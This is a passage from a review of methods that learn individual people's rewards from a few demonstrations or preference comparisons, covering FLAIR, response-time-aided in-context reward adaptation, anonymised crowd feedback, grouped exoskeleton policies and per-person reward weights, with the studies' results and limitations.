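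FLAIR needed 77% fewer practice episodes than learning each policy separately. On a simulated pendulum, its threshold separated demonstrations that needed a new strategy from the rest with an area under the ROC curve of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a larger test, Chen and colleagues generated 95 of 100 demonstrations by randomly blending five policies. FLAIR ended with 17 strategies on the pendulum, 10 on a lunar lander and 6 on a walking robot. These counts are all far below 100, but 17 is more than three times the number of policies behind the data.

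In a table-tennis study, one person taught a robot arm four strokes, and 28 others each demonstrated a preferred stroke. Participants rated FLAIR's closest blend of the four strokes 66.9 out of 80 for hitting the ball well and 96.6 out of 120 for matching their style, compared with 56.6 and 90.0 for policies learned from scratch with 20 practice episodes. The robot could only blend its four strokes, so the study doesn't show how well FLAIR handles a new one. Chen and colleagues add that unrepresentative early demonstrations can bias everything learned later, and that the learned rewards drift during training.

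*Generalize and Guide* (2026) also learns from a few demonstrations by transferring knowledge from demonstrations of other tasks, but it adapts to a new task rather than a new person.

### Inferring a reward from a few answers

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train a transformer on many people's comparisons so that it can predict a newcomer's next comparison from their first few, without retraining. They prove that with choices alone, a simple one-layer version makes wrong predictions for some people, even with unlimited examples. This seems to be a limit of the architecture, although they attribute it to binary choices. Ordinary logistic regression can recover a linear reward from enough varied choices if the Bradley–Terry model holds.

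Their remedy is to add response times. In the model they use, people decide faster when their preference is stronger, and the average choice (coded +1 or −1) divided by the average response time equals twice the reward difference. In simulations with an unfamiliar kind of person, this raised accuracy from 78.3% to 89.1% for the simple model and from 69.4% to 87.5% for GPT-2. For familiar people, accuracy fell slightly. They also tested GPT-2 on food choices by 42 people, treating a small subset as a new type:

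| Choices seen from the new type | Without response times | With response times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

The theory averages response times over many people who share a reward, so it doesn't cover a single newcomer whose type is unknown.

*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need to know who gave which answer. It encodes each trajectory as a vector, subtracts the rejected trajectory from the preferred one in every comparison, and finds the main directions along which these differences vary. A newcomer's reward is a weighted sum of the directions. Each weight depends on how well its direction predicts the newcomer's answers on average, so the weights don't concentrate on one direction as answers accumulate. If two directions typically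 give the newcomer's answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their weights are in the ratio 1.8 to 1 after three answers and after 30. Bayesian updating that assumed the newcomer's reward was one of the two, starting from even odds, would reach odds of 5.8 to 1 after three answers and 46 million to 1 after 30.

With 30 answers from simulated users whose goal was missing from the training data, the method predicted 78.0% of further preferences in a driving task and 94.3% in a reaching task. Variational preference learning, which needs annotators' identities, predicted 42.7% and 42.3%, though its results varied widely between runs. Good predictions didn't always lead to good behaviour. In a kitchen with four possible tasks and familiar users, the version without annotators' identities predicted 72% of preferences, but its policies completed the preferred task only 5% of the time. A version with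 identities predicted 78% of preferences, and its policies completed the preferred task 66% of the time.

### Fixed groups or individual weights

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, keep discrete groups but let whoever deploys the robot choose the number. They argue for this because every extra policy adds to the software validation and clinical evaluation that a medical exoskeleton must pass. Their method, PREC, learns a shared representation of movement and then sorts users by expectation-maximization, with a small weight on the groups they don't belong to. With 30 simulated users, 50 good-or-bad labels each and five groups, its silhouette score (higher when groups are better separated) was 0.54, compared with 0.27 for the best alternative. With two groups, the scores were 0.64 and 0.62. When labels were scarce, its policies also served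 users better on average than models fitted to each person. The formula that sorts users could also place a newcomer, but it has no option for a new group.

At the other extreme, *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learns features everyone shares and separate weights for each person. For a new person, the features stay fixed and the weights are fitted by logistic regression. The simulated users each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length, which allows 8,192 kinds of user. A mixture could need a separate type for each kind, while this model used 32 features. After ten examples from each of 500 new users, it correctly predicted about 70% of their preferences, while two large language models given the same examples did no better than chance.

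Whether to use types or individual weights depends on how tastes combine. If people who like speed also tend to dislike tolls and scenery, assigning someone to a type lets us predict their other choices from a few journeys. If each taste varies independently, individual weights need far fewer parameters. The two designs also call for different data. Barreto and colleagues' error bound is smallest when every training example comes from a different person, but one example per person provides almost no evidence about which people share a type.
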